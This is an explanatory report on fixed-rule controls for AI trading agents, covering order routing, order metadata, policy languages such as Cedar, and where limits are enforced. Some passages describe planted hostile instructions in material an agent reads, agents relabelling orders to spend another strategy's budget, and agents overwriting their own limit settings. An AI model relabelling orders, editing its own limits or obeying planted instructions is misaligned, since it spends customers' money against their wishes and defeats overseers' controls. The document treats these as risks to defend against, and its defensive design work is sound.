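# Rule-based controls on autonomous trading agents: order limits, metadata and market context

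## How an AI agent's order reaches a market

A trading agent is software that decides on orders to buy or sell and submits them for a customer's account. The agents that ordinary investors began using in 2026 run largely on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a customer can let one trade without approving each order. Rule-based controls are fixed checks on those orders, such as a ceiling on an order's money value or a list of the shares an account may hold. A program compares the recorded facts about an order with limits that someone chose beforehand, then lets the order through or stops it. Brokers and exchanges used such checks to catch mistyped quantities and faulty programs long before language models existed.

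How much a rule-based check can catch depends on where it sits on an order's route and what kind of software sent the order.

### Orders, quotes and the order book

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, such as 40 shares of one company. A market order is carried out at whatever price is available. A limit order sets the highest price the customer will pay or the lowest they will accept. Private customers generally cannot send orders directly to an exchange, the marketplace that matches buyers' orders with sellers'. They go through a broker, a licensed firm that holds the customer's account and passes the orders on.

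The exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of the limit orders still waiting for a match, sorted by price. The quote consists of the highest price a waiting buyer offers and the lowest price a waiting seller asks. If those are $99.90 and $100.10, the middle of the quote is $100.00. This midpoint often serves as the reference price, the market price against which a control checks an order. A buyer who wants shares immediately pays $100.10, and the seller is the counterparty to the trade.

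Notional value is the money value of what an order would trade, calculated as quantity times price. An order for 40 shares at $100.20 has a notional value of $4,008. For derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else), notional value is quantity times price times a contract multiplier. One futures contract at a price of 6,000 with a multiplier of $50 has a notional value of $300,000, although the quantity on the order is 1.

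### An example account

Take an invented customer who puts $100,000 into an account for an agent to trade. Five rules apply to it:

1. The agent may trade only listed US shares that are on an approved list.
2. An order above $5,000 needs a person's approval.
3. No order may exceed $10,000.
4. Purchases may not exceed $30,000 a day.
5. An order's price must lie within 2% of the middle of the current quote.

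The gate is the program that applies the rules. It checks each order before it reaches the market, then passes, holds or rejects it. The $10,000 ceiling is a hard block, a rejection that neither the agent nor the customer can override at the time. The $5,000 threshold is a soft block, which means an authorised person can release the order. The fourth rule is a cumulative limit, so the gate must keep a running total to apply it. The fifth is a price collar, which allows prices from $98.00 to $102.00 given the quote above.

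### From decision to trade

Suppose the agent reads a toolmaker's quarterly results, looks up the share price and decides to buy 40 shares at no more than $100.20. A language model produces text, so it needs other software to place the order. The model writes a structured request, and the application around it sends the request to a tool server, the interface through which the agent reads account data and submits orders. Many brokers build their tool servers on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes as an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside apps and services.

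Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for fetching live quotes for up to 20 stocks, checking the portfolio and its buying power, and placing, cancelling or looking up an order. A separate tool simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. The agent receives these warnings as text, which it can misread or ignore, but it cannot bypass a rejection at the gate in the same way.

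The tool server turns the request into an order that specifies the account, the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity (40 shares) and the limit price ($100.20). The broker's gate then checks the order against the five rules. The toolmaker is on the approved list, and the notional value of $4,008 is below both size thresholds. If the agent has already bought $12,000 of shares that day, the new total would be $16,008, well inside the daily limit. The price is 0.2% above the middle of the quote, and the order passes. An order for 60 shares, worth $6,012, would have been held for the customer's approval. If a slip had turned 40 into 400, the gate would have rejected the resulting $40,080 order.

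The broker now sends the order to the exchange, which runs its own checks and looks in its order book for sellers. Suppose the book has 30 shares on offer at $100.10 and 200 more at $100.20. The order takes all 30 of the cheaper shares and 10 of the others, for a total of $4,005, possibly from two different counterparties. A clearing firm then makes sure the cash and shares change hands. At Robinhood, Robinhood Financial acts as the broker and its sister company, Robinhood Securities, clears the trades.

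(The route is often shorter than this. American brokers send many small customers' orders to wholesale trading firms, which buy and sell from their own holdings, so these orders never enter an exchange's book. That changes who performs the last checks. The broker's gate comes earlier and applies either way.)

An order can be stopped at several points along this path. The agent may drop the idea, the customer may refuse approval, or the tool server may turn the request down, for instance because it offers no tool for that kind of trade. The gate or the exchange can then reject the order, and the exchange can also suspend trading in the share. If no one is selling at the order's price, the order waits in the book, and the agent, the customer or the broker can still cancel it. Once the exchange has matched the order, they can no longer do so. Exchanges do annul trades at plainly mistaken prices,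 but rarely, and a customer who regrets a purchase will normally have to sell the shares at the market price at that time.

The match therefore separates two kinds of control. A gate acts before the trade, while post-trade surveillance examines orders and trades after submission for errors and misconduct. Each has information or powers that the other lacks. Suppose the agent places seven purchases like the one above, totaling $28,056, in the last minutes before the exchange fixes the day's closing price. The gate passes all seven because each is small and the total stays under $30,000. Someone who reads the day's record afterwards can see all seven together and may well question what the agent was doing, but by then the account owns the shares.

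Some useful features that brokers present as safeguards operate only after a trade has happened. Robinhood (2026) notifies customers whenever an agent trades, and its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did.

### Algorithms and language-model agents

Software traded shares for decades before AI agents did. In a conventional trading algorithm, a programmer writes the order logic in advance, such as buying $100 worth of a share if its price falls 2% below yesterday's close. The programmer can run that logic over old prices (backtesting) and inspect each order it would have sent. The same data will produce the same orders each time. More elaborate systems use machine learning to forecast prices, but according to *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), those models typically produce only a prediction. Agents built on language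 models usually run a full loop in which they take in market information, store past experience, reason about what to do, trade, and learn from the result.

An agent's inputs include text, and its decision is also text. A language model generates its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same agent in the same situation may buy on one run and wait on the next. Rewording an instruction or changing the model version can also change the decision.

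Robinhood's sample instructions include both fixed trading rules and open-ended tasks. One tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock each time it falls 2% or more in a day, which is an algorithm written in English. Another asks it to go through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The second instruction contains no order logic to test, because the agent develops that logic when it reads the reports.

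Controls on automated trading were developed for conventional trading programs, and some of their assumptions hold less well for AI agents. One assumption is that a firm can learn what a program will do by testing it. A backtest of an agent shows only what one model did on one run. It may also overstate the agent's performance, because the model may have been trained on text written after the test period that reveals how prices moved. Published research offers only partial reassurance. Xia and colleagues identified 80 systems that issue trading decisions and that researchers had tested by following those decisions through in a simulated or real market. They found a reported chronological split of the data for 50 of the 80 systems and an explicit figure for trading costs for 47.

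Another assumption is that the inputs are numbers from feeds the operator selected, as they are for an ordinary algorithm. An agent reads prose, much of it written by strangers. Robinhood (2026) announced add-on data services for its agents, including one that tracks social-media chatter about thousands of US stocks. A false rumour, or a passage that someone planted for agents to find, can lead to an order with nothing unusual about its size or price.

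Typing errors aside, a broker could once assume that an order from a customer's account was what the customer wanted. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 supervisory report that agents could act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to follow, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

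According to the consumer-finance site Finder, a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip on 22 February 2026 but sent its entire holdings instead, which the bot reported were worth about a quarter of a million dollars. An OpenAI employee had set it up days before with $50,000 and an instruction to make no mistakes. Finder points out that brokers' safeguards would not have helped, since the bot was not a broker's customer. However, a cap on transfer size, enforced by a program outside the model, would have stopped this mistake without any information about why the bot made it.

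An agent can also send more orders in a day than a person using a phone, and it can watch the market around the clock. Robinhood's risk disclosure warns that strategies of this kind may move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time. A customer who plans to supervise an agent by watching it trade may find that the trades are finished before they have read about the first one.

An order for $40,080 exceeds a $10,000 ceiling whether it came from a typing error, a broken program or a misunderstood sentence. This is the main argument for putting fixed rules around software whose reasoning nobody can fully test. However, a $4,008 purchase passes the same check even when the reason for it is bad.

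### Retail access in 2026

Agents of both kinds reached ordinary customers within about four months. The brokerage Public (2026) began rolling out its agent on 31 March. A customer describes a strategy in plain words, the software asks follow-up questions until it has exact triggers and timing, and the customer then activates the result. SoFi's Composer, which arrived in late June, follows rules that the customer sets and can backtest first. These two products resemble conventional algorithms because the trading conditions are set before trading starts.

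Robinhood and Coinbase left more to the agent. On 27 May Robinhood let customers connect an outside agent of their choice to a separate account, at first for shares only. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June with a service that covers both coins and derivatives. Its customers can ask for a single recommendation. They can also give the agent an investment thesis and let it run the strategy alone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). Robinhood soon added options and confirmed on 1 July that crypto would come next, as Finder reported. At the end of September it announced agents inside its own app. These agents need no technical setup and ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns that off.

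Figures on use come mostly from Robinhood. By 29 September, more than 150,000 of its customers had opened accounts for agents. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. In Robinhood's own announcement, however, that number counts uses of its tools, which include looking up quotes as well as placing orders. This is roughly 200 uses per account per day, most of which could be only reading data. The announcement gives no count of orders.

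Agents' accounts still hold little money. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors on 27 October that these accounts held more than $250 million and that use was accelerating, according to the Chinese version of the call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Monthly data from Robinhood (2026) show 28.9 million customers with money in their accounts and $383 billion on the whole platform at the end of October, so agents' accounts hold less than a tenth of 1% of the assets. Dividing the $250 million by the 150,000 accounts gives an average of about $1,700, which is rough because the two counts are a month apart. The example account, at $100,000, is about sixty times larger. In an account of average size, a $10,000 limit on each purchase would have no effect because the agent would run out of cash first.

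## How a rule reads an order's metadata and decides

An order arrives at the gate as a short record of named fields. A rule can use only the order's metadata, which consists of those fields and whatever the gate can add to them. Many brokers and exchanges accept orders in the FIX (Financial Information eXchange) format. *New Order Single (MsgType=D)*, the trading-software company CQG's specification for one FIX message, requires the instrument, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and the order type. The exchange operator Cboe's order format also has fields for the account, an operator's ID and markers for algorithmic and manual orders. A gate may also record the venue (the market where the order should trade), the counterparty if the order names one, an identifier for the algorithm, and a strategy label naming the trading plan behind the order.

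Limits in money need a figure that is often in none of the fields, so the gate calculates it:

notional value = quantity × price × contract multiplier × exchange rate

The multiplier is 1 for shares, and the exchange rate converts the instrument's currency into the account's. For an account that may trade European index futures, one contract at a price of 5,000, with a multiplier of €10 and the euro at $1.10, has a notional value of 1 × 5,000 × 10 × 1.10 = $55,000. A gate that left out the multiplier would get $5,500 and, under the example account's limits, would ask the customer to approve an order it should have rejected.

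Even multiplying quantity by price can fail to give an order's correct value. CQG requires a price only for limit and stop-limit orders, so a market order can arrive without one, and the gate has to take a price from the current quote. Saxo Bank's *Custom Tags* describes orders for an amount of cash instead of a number of shares, in which the quantity field must be zero. A rule that multiplied quantity by price would value a $50,000 cash order at zero and let it through.

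### Who supplies each field

| Supplier | Fields | Typical fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Instrument, side, quantity, order type, limit price, requested venue, named counterparty or destination, strategy label, stated reason | A mistaken decision or a false description |
| Gate | Account, agent or algorithm identifier, arrival time, purchases so far today, recorded approvals | A wrong entry in the gate's own records |
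| Market and reference data | Quote, exchange rate, contract multiplier, trading status | Outdated or incorrect data |

Some of the fields an agent fills in are more reliable than others. Quantity, price and instrument are instructions to the broker. If the agent writes 400, the broker will try to buy 400, so a rule that checks the quantity has the right number even if the agent meant 40. A strategy label only describes the order, so it can be false without changing the trade. An agent could write "dividend portfolio" on an order for a speculative biotech share, and the broker would still buy the share. This doesn't require a deceptive agent, since a language model can pick the wrong label by mistake.

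An identifier attached by the gate is stronger evidence because the agent cannot write it. Each agent logs in with its own secret key. The gate looks up which agent and account the key belongs to, adds both to the record and ignores any values the agent supplied for them. If the key has stayed secret, the identifier shows which program sent the order, but not why.

*Authoring temporal policies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives an example of the weaker kind of evidence. One sample rule allows three transfers in five minutes within a session and blocks the fourth. But the caller supplies the session ID, and AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session. Starting a new session would not reset a count tied to the account, which the gate reads from the login.

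Approval is another fact that an agent should not be able to supply. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions, the host program derives the relevant facts from its own records, so a model's claim that the customer has approved cannot satisfy a rule. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) similarly accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages.

An identifier reveals less when many programs share it. Indian rules require every algorithmic order to carry a unique identifier from the exchange, which creates an audit trail, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). But for algorithmic orders from brokers' internet and mobile platforms, India's National Stock Exchange specified a tag of twelve 4s followed by a 0, 2 or 4 (NSE, 2025). This tag identifies the type of order but cannot distinguish one customer's program from another's.

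### From a condition to a decision

A rule is a condition on the record plus the answer to return when the condition holds. The possible answers are allow, ask a person and reject. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents under rules. It defines the decision as a function of the requested tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy, with the outcomes ALLOW, PROMPT and DENY.

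The simplest useful rule is an approved list, which names what the agent may trade and excludes everything else. A list of prohibited instruments is riskier because even if it names every leveraged fund on the market today, the gate will still allow one that launches tomorrow. Default rejection applies the idea of an approved list to the whole policy, so the gate rejects an order unless some rule permits it.

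Rules can also conflict. Some systems work down a list and stop at the first rule that matches, so the sequence matters. If "allow approved shares" is above "reject orders over $10,000", a $40,000 order for an approved share passes. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, the sequence makes no difference, which AWS proved with automated reasoning. According to its documentation, Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches, allows it if only "permit" rules match, and denies it if nothing matches. Agentao gets some of the same protection by always running hard safety checks before the ordinary rules.

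With three possible answers, the natural extension is to apply the strictest one. Reject overrides ask, and ask overrides allow, so a person's approval under one rule cannot release an order that another rule prohibits. Cedar itself returns only allow or deny, so an application that needs approvals has to add that step, for instance by denying the order until the gate has recorded an approval.

The way someone writes a rule also determines what happens when a field is missing. The $10,000 ceiling could take either of these forms in Cedar:

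```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PlaceOrder", resource)
when { context.value <= 10000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"PlaceOrder", resource)
when { context.value > 10000 };
```

If the value is missing, neither comparison works, and both rules produce errors. Cedar skips rules that produce errors. Skipping the `permit` rule leaves the order without permission, so Cedar denies it. Skipping the `forbid` rule removes the ceiling, so the order passes if any other rule permits it. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but they worried that adding one faulty rule to 100 working ones could shut down an application. The application can still inspect the error report and refuse the order. The NOMOS gate has the same asymmetry, so Yu and colleagues prefer the permitting form for rules about confirmation and authorization.

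Wrong values are harder to catch because the comparison works normally. Some come from rounding. AWS limits decimals in its agent gateway to four places, while bitcoin amounts can have eight, so a gate there would need to count in bitcoin's smallest unit or compare dollar values. Outdated prices are probably a more common problem. If a data feed froze with a share at $100 and the share has since risen to $120, a market order for 95 shares appears to be worth $9,500 but will cost about $11,400. The old quote looks normal except for its timestamp, so the gate must check that. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, lists warnings about old data feeds among the controls expected even of firms that do no algorithmic trading.

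### The example account's policy

The five rules of the example account fit in a few lines of pseudocode. The account's shares all trade in dollars, so the multiplier and exchange rate are both 1.

```
# A comparison with a missing or outdated value counts as false.

price = the limit price, or for a market order
        the current ask (buying) or bid (selling)
value = quantity * price
mid   = (bid + ask) / 2

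within_limits =
    instrument is on the approved list               # rule 1
    and quantity > 0
    and value <= 10000                               # rule 3
    and (side is SELL or
         (side is BUY and bought_today + value <= 30000))   # rule 4
    and 0.98 * mid <= price <= 1.02 * mid            # rule 5

if within_limits and value <= 5000:   ALLOW
else if within_limits:                ASK            # rule 2
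else:                                 REJECT
```

The policy's last line rejects the order, so it covers every case that nobody thought of. The check that the quantity is above zero stops Saxo-style cash orders, which this policy cannot value. It also stops orders with negative quantities, whose negative value would be below every maximum.

Take the toolmaker's shares again, with the quote at $99.90 to $100.10 and $12,000 of purchases already made that day. The gate considers each of these orders separately:

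| Order | Value | Day's purchases if filled | Distance from midpoint | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 45 at no more than $99.80 | $4,491 | $16,491 | 0.2% | Allow |
| Buy 80 at the market price | $8,008 | $20,008 | 0.1% | Ask |
| Buy 70 at no more than $103.00 | $7,210 | $19,210 | 3.0% | Reject |

The gate rejects the order for 70 shares because its price fails the collar, so the customer never gets the approval request that the order's size would otherwise have triggered.

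The $8,008 for the market order is an estimate, and the price may change while the customer is deciding, so the gate should run the rules again with a fresh quote after the customer approves. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to the exact proposal and to the state of the records at that moment, and accepts it only once.

### Rules about counterparties

A counterparty rule can be an approved list of people or firms the agent may deal with. It can also be a credit limit, which caps how much the account would lose if one of them failed to pay. Xia and colleagues list counterparties alongside single assets and sectors as things for which a firm may limit its exposure. The check is

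current exposure to the counterparty + exposure the new trade would add ≤ limit for that counterparty

Suppose a fund's agent trades currencies directly with banks, and the fund accepts at most $2 million of exposure to each. The fund already has $1.7 million of exposure to one bank and $500,000 to another. A trade that adds $400,000 would exceed the limit at the first bank but not at the second.

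These rules suit bilateral trading, where two parties agree on a deal directly and each depends on the other to deliver. The counterparty's name is known before the trade, so the gate can check it. On most exchanges the order book is anonymous, so the gate can't check who will take the other side before the orders match. The counterparty's identity also matters less on an exchange, because a clearing house normally steps in between buyer and seller, and each then has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the other. Brokers do apply credit limits to exchange trades, but those limits cover the broker's own customers. ESMA expects a firm that gives clients direct access to a market to base its controls on each client's credit and risk limits, and to keep sole authority over those controls.

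Approved lists suit crypto transfers even better, because the request includes the destination address and the sender cannot reverse a confirmed transfer. An approved list of addresses would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending away its holdings, but it would also have stopped the small tip to a stranger. This kind of rule therefore blocks intended payments when the purpose is to pay strangers.

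Yu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in simulated banking. Their rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's transaction history. The researchers planted hostile instructions in material that the agent read. The rule cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks that difference could be chance. One legitimate payment failed because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent an unwanted payment to someone already in the history. The rule permits such payments because it checks who the recipient is but not whether they should receive that particular payment.

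The origin of an address can serve as evidence too. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure that labels each value by its source. A value that exactly matches the user's input gets the user's label, and one that matches a tool's output gets that tool's. A value that carries authority, such as a payment destination, gets low trust if its source is unclear. An address that the customer typed would then get more trust than one from a web page.

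### Rules about strategies

A strategy rule gives each trading plan its own budget and permitted instruments. The example customer might set aside $20,000 for shares of large dividend-paying companies and $5,000 for small AI suppliers, with a separate approved list for each. The gate must then match each order to a plan. A label from the agent is poor evidence of which plan an order belongs to, because an agent that has used up the dividend budget can relabel its next order and spend the AI supplier budget.

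Giving each strategy its own login key solves this only if the agent cannot choose between the keys, because an agent holding more than one could still choose its own label. It is safer to give each strategy a separate agent or account. Robinhood's separate account for agents is a crude version of this, since the money in the account is the budget.

*AllPath* (2026) describes another solution, used in a deployed trading agent. Each strategy is a file of rules, which ordinary code checks against live quotes every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's condition holds, the code either sends an order through a risk gate or queues it for a person, depending on the authorization attached to that rule. The code can identify which strategy produced the order because it ran the rule itself. The language model that talks to the operator can propose orders and changes to a strategy, but it cannot edit the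 files or approve its own proposals. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents, likewise recommends keeping position sizes and loss limits in code that the model cannot rewrite.

Rules that apply to a strategy also need a definition of what counts as one. ESMA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that autonomously pursues a defined objective and results in observable trading behaviour. It wants supervisors to be able to link disorderly or abusive trading to the strategy responsible, which is difficult when some firms lump many activities together and others claim to have thousands of strategies. The same vagueness would undermine budgets, because a $5,000 limit per strategy restrains very little if the agent can create a new strategy at any time. ESMA's definition is also hard to apply to an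 instruction such as "build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers", because the agent may change its decision logic each time it reads the news.

### Policy languages and systems for checking agents

A broker can write all these rules in an ordinary programming language, and for five rules that is probably the easiest choice. Policy languages become useful when there are hundreds of rules, or when the people who review them are not programmers. They keep the rules separate from the application and restrict what a rule can do, which makes automatic checking easier. MCP, the standard behind many brokers' tool servers, leaves authorization policy largely to whoever builds the server, as *Mandato* (2026) notes. *Mandato* proposes digitally signed mandates for agents' actions and traces part of the approach to XACML, an older standard that separates the component that makes a decision from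 the one that enforces it.

AWS put Cedar into a gateway between agents and their tools and made this available to all its customers in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything the policy does not permit. For a trading agent, each Cedar request would specify the agent, the action (placing an order), the account it acts on and the context (quantity, price and calculated value).

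Cedar keeps no history between requests, so it can check the total of today's purchases only if the gate calculates and supplies it. Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in August 2026, extends Cedar with rules about what the agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). One of AWS's sample rules permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which prevents the agent from sending money to an account number it invented. A similar rule could allow an order only if the agent had fetched a quote for the same share in the past minute.

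*Sapien* (2026) describes allowed sequences of actions with patterns similar to those in a text search, and can carry a value such as a ticker symbol from one step to the next. It also allows conditions in plain English, which a language model evaluates. These conditions would help with a rule like "only companies in the AI supply chain", but they lack the predictability that makes fixed rules attractive.

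Many agents now work in teams, where one might read the news and recommend trades while another places the orders. A check on the order would not normally reveal that the recommendation came from an unreliable website. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks how actions depend on earlier events, including those involving other agents, so a rule can take the website into account. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the success rate on six selected customer-service tasks from 58% to 98%, but six tasks are too few to predict how it would perform elsewhere.

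### Translating written policy with a language model

Firms usually write their policies in English, and several systems use language models to turn them into code. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, an instruction to let an agent process refunds under $500 becomes a Cedar rule with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. The same guide warns against words such as "reasonable", which give the model no number to use, and against conditions of the form "A or B and C". A customer who writes "the agent may buy index funds or technology shares and must stay under $5,000" may want the limit to cover both, but a model could apply it only to technology shares.

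Such translations go wrong fairly often. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, five times each. Of the candidate rules, 37% for the airline and 13% for the retailer had structural defects, meaning they named real tools but could not work as written. One retail rule required users to authenticate before any action but also blocked the lookups that perform the authentication, so no customer could have authenticated. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake. Simple automatic checks repaired or removed these rules, and the share of record-changing actions that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%.

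A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. In a separate telecom test, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's version prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

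A broker could do the same with last month's orders. Replay is good at exposing rules that block too much, but a rule that blocks too little would just seem to trigger rarely. Finding those rules takes test orders with known answers, such as one for exactly $10,000 and another for a cent more. Xia and colleagues also recommend fixed test sets, because translation by a language model adds randomness to a layer that people expect to be predictable. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) needed automatic tests for its own translator, and reports that repeated runs on the same text can still produce different code. It therefore makes sense to translate once, have a person review the result and keep that version until someone deliberately changes it.

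Some systems translate at run time instead. Progent, an earlier system that Yu and colleagues tested for comparison, can have a model write new rules for each user request. In the banking tests, it let 5.6% of attacks through, mostly on requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name the recipient, so the model has nothing to base a rule on. Progent's developers report no successful attacks with handwritten policies.

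Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used one model to translate a written policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar rules, a conventional program to check the rules for errors and contradictions, and another model to judge whether they matched the policy. They then replayed recorded agent runs against the rules. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Many of those blocks may have been correct, since the policy required confirmation before any change and the benchmark had no such policy when the runs were recorded. But a policy that rejected every change would have scored 100%, so the block rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how useful the agent remained, and they warn that developers may switch protections off if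 the rules are too narrow.

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie and Rashi (2026) propose using formal proof to check orders against trading rules. A model would translate a limit, such as 10% of the firm's available daily capital, into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and an order would go ahead only if Lean could prove that it complied. The proof would guarantee that the order satisfies the Lean version of the rule, but not that this version matches what the compliance officer meant. For example, the two might differ on whether "available" capital includes money committed to orders still waiting in the book. Rashie and Rashi identify translation as the system's main vulnerability and acknowledge that rewording or hostile text can change a rule's meaning at that step. For a limit that compares two numbers, a proof adds little to an ordinary comparison. Most of the risk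 is in choosing the wrong numbers, and someone who knows the policy's purpose still has to check them.

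## Where the rules run: prompt, tool server, broker or exchange

A $10,000 limit per order can be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a line of code on the customer's laptop or a setting at the broker. These are very different controls, even with identical wording, because the agent may be able to change the limit in one place but not another, or reach the market by a route that bypasses the check.

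| Place | Who can change the limit | Information available to the check | What happens when it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Whoever writes the instructions, though other text the model reads can weaken them | Any text supplied to the model | The order goes on to the next check, and often nobody notices |
| Agent's program | The developer or customer, and the agent too if it can edit its own settings | The agent's orders, data feeds and stated reasons | Orders go on unchecked, or the agent stops |
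| Tool server | The company or developer that runs it | Requests sent through that server, and account data it fetches | A missing check lets orders through to the broker, while an outage cuts off the agent |
| Broker's gate | The broker, and the customer for any settings the broker offers | All orders, cash and positions in the account, whichever app they came from | Orders stop, or reach the market with only the exchange's checks left |
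| Exchange | The exchange, under its own rules | Orders from all its members, but not a customer's private limits | A fault can affect everyone trading there |
| Crypto wallet or smart contract | The wallet provider, or whoever holds the controlling keys | The transfer, its destination and data on the blockchain | Funds may get stuck, or leave for good |

(A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns which coins. It can hold funds and release them only under conditions written in its code.)

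### Instructions in the prompt

Suppose the prompt prohibits orders above $10,000. The model processes that line together with the account balance, the news and the rest of the conversation, then writes its next request. Training makes it likely to follow the instruction, but no step is guaranteed to multiply quantity by price and compare the result with $10,000. The model may get the multiplication wrong, or give more weight to a later instruction to invest the remaining $25,000 today. If each order had a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the limit, an agent placing 50 orders a day would break it about once a month.

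There is less experimental evidence on where to run the rules than one might expect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a trading agent called Raven-Agent in *Beyond Forecasting*. It trades on prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The researchers keep its risk checks outside the prompt, partly because they read an earlier experiment as showing that models "frequently ignored" risk guidance in their prompts.

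*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models acted every 15 to 45 minutes, and nobody could override their individual trades. A standard prompt included advice on position sizing and an instruction to trade only when they expected a profit after fees. Code enforced two limits. It stopped any model from putting more than 15% of its account's value into one market, and it rejected any trade that the account couldn't pay for. By the end, after 2,916 trades, all six had lost money, with returns between -16.0% and -30.8%.

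These losses don't show that the models ignored the guidance. Zhang and colleagues report no count of ignored instructions, and a model that followed the advice could still lose money by forecasting badly. Most of the settled positions were bets on the weather, and the model with the largest loss won 15.4% of its settled bets. On a second exchange, Polymarket, the same six models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks. Violations would also have been hard to count, because the advice was to base position size on conviction, timing, risk and available capital, with no numerical limit. A better test would put the same numerical limit in the prompt for some runs and in code for others, then count the orders that exceeded it.

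Raven-Agent's results also don't show whether a rule works better in code or in a prompt, because all five trading policies tested were fixed rules. Wang and colleagues replayed archived forecasts under each policy. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked, while Raven-Agent's full set of checks and sizing rules gained 15.9% over 42 trades. With the same checks but a fixed $10 stake, those 42 trades lost 4.7%, so most of the improvement came from the sizing.

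The argument for code is therefore mainly about how the two mechanisms work. A comparison in code runs on every order that reaches it and gives the same result regardless of the conversation. A prompt rule is still useful for instructions that are hard to express as a comparison, such as "prefer companies with little debt". It also makes sense to tell the model about the limits enforced in code, so that it submits fewer orders that the gate will reject.

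### The agent's program and the tool server

The program that calls the model is the closest place to the model where a limit can be enforced. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, an October 2026 survey of options-trading agents by Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena, describes a careful example, a hackathon entry called alpaca-options-agent that runs its risk checks before it calls the model. The model can decline a trade that passed the checks but can't revive one that failed. OpenProphet, another open-source agent, has a weaker design because the agent can overwrite the settings that contain its limits.

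Code in the agent's program has the most information about why an order exists, including the forecast and strategy behind it, but it often has less information about the account. Suppose the agent has bought $12,000 of shares today and the customer has bought another $20,000 by phone. A counter in the agent's program would show $12,000 unless the program also fetched the account's history. The broker's total would be $32,000, already over the example account's daily limit.

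A limit on the tool server applies to every agent that connects through it, even if the model changes. The most dependable restriction on the server is often to leave a tool out. Coinbase's agent connections include no tool for withdrawing crypto or cash, so a confused agent can't make a withdrawal through them. Zhang and colleagues similarly limited their models to a trading interface, web search and a place for notes, and the surrounding program rejected calls to anything else.

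But a check applies only to the requests that pass through it. The server from the brokerage Webull has controls on the value and quantity of orders, but Wang and Saxena found that its code for options orders never called them. Someone who only read the list of features, or only tested share orders, would miss this mistake.

### The broker, the exchange and the wallet

The broker's checks are harder to avoid, since every order for the account has to go through the broker, whichever program sent it. The brokerage Alpaca has a tool server that sends options orders without asking for confirmation, but Alpaca itself rejects any order to sell an uncovered option, meaning one that the customer doesn't hold the shares or cash to back. That rule applies to every agent that trades through Alpaca, including those whose developers never thought about the problem. Of the 215 open-source projects that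 Wang and Saxena judged eligible for their survey, 136 name Alpaca in their descriptions. Two open-source servers for other brokers, tasty-agent and schwab-mcp, have no check for uncovered options in their code, so what their agents can sell depends on the options permissions of the connected account.

The broker's gate also has no data on the customer's accounts at other brokers, and it has the agent's reasons only if the agent supplies them. It can enforce a private limit, such as "never more than $5,000 in one biotech company", only if the broker lets customers set that kind of limit. Otherwise, the customer needs a separate gate between the agent and the broker.

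An exchange can reject an order that is extremely large or far from the market price, and because it receives orders from many brokers, it can detect a disturbance that no single broker could. But a $40,080 order is ordinary on an exchange. The example account's $10,000 ceiling exists only in the customer's arrangements, so if the broker misses the order, the exchange has no reason to stop it.

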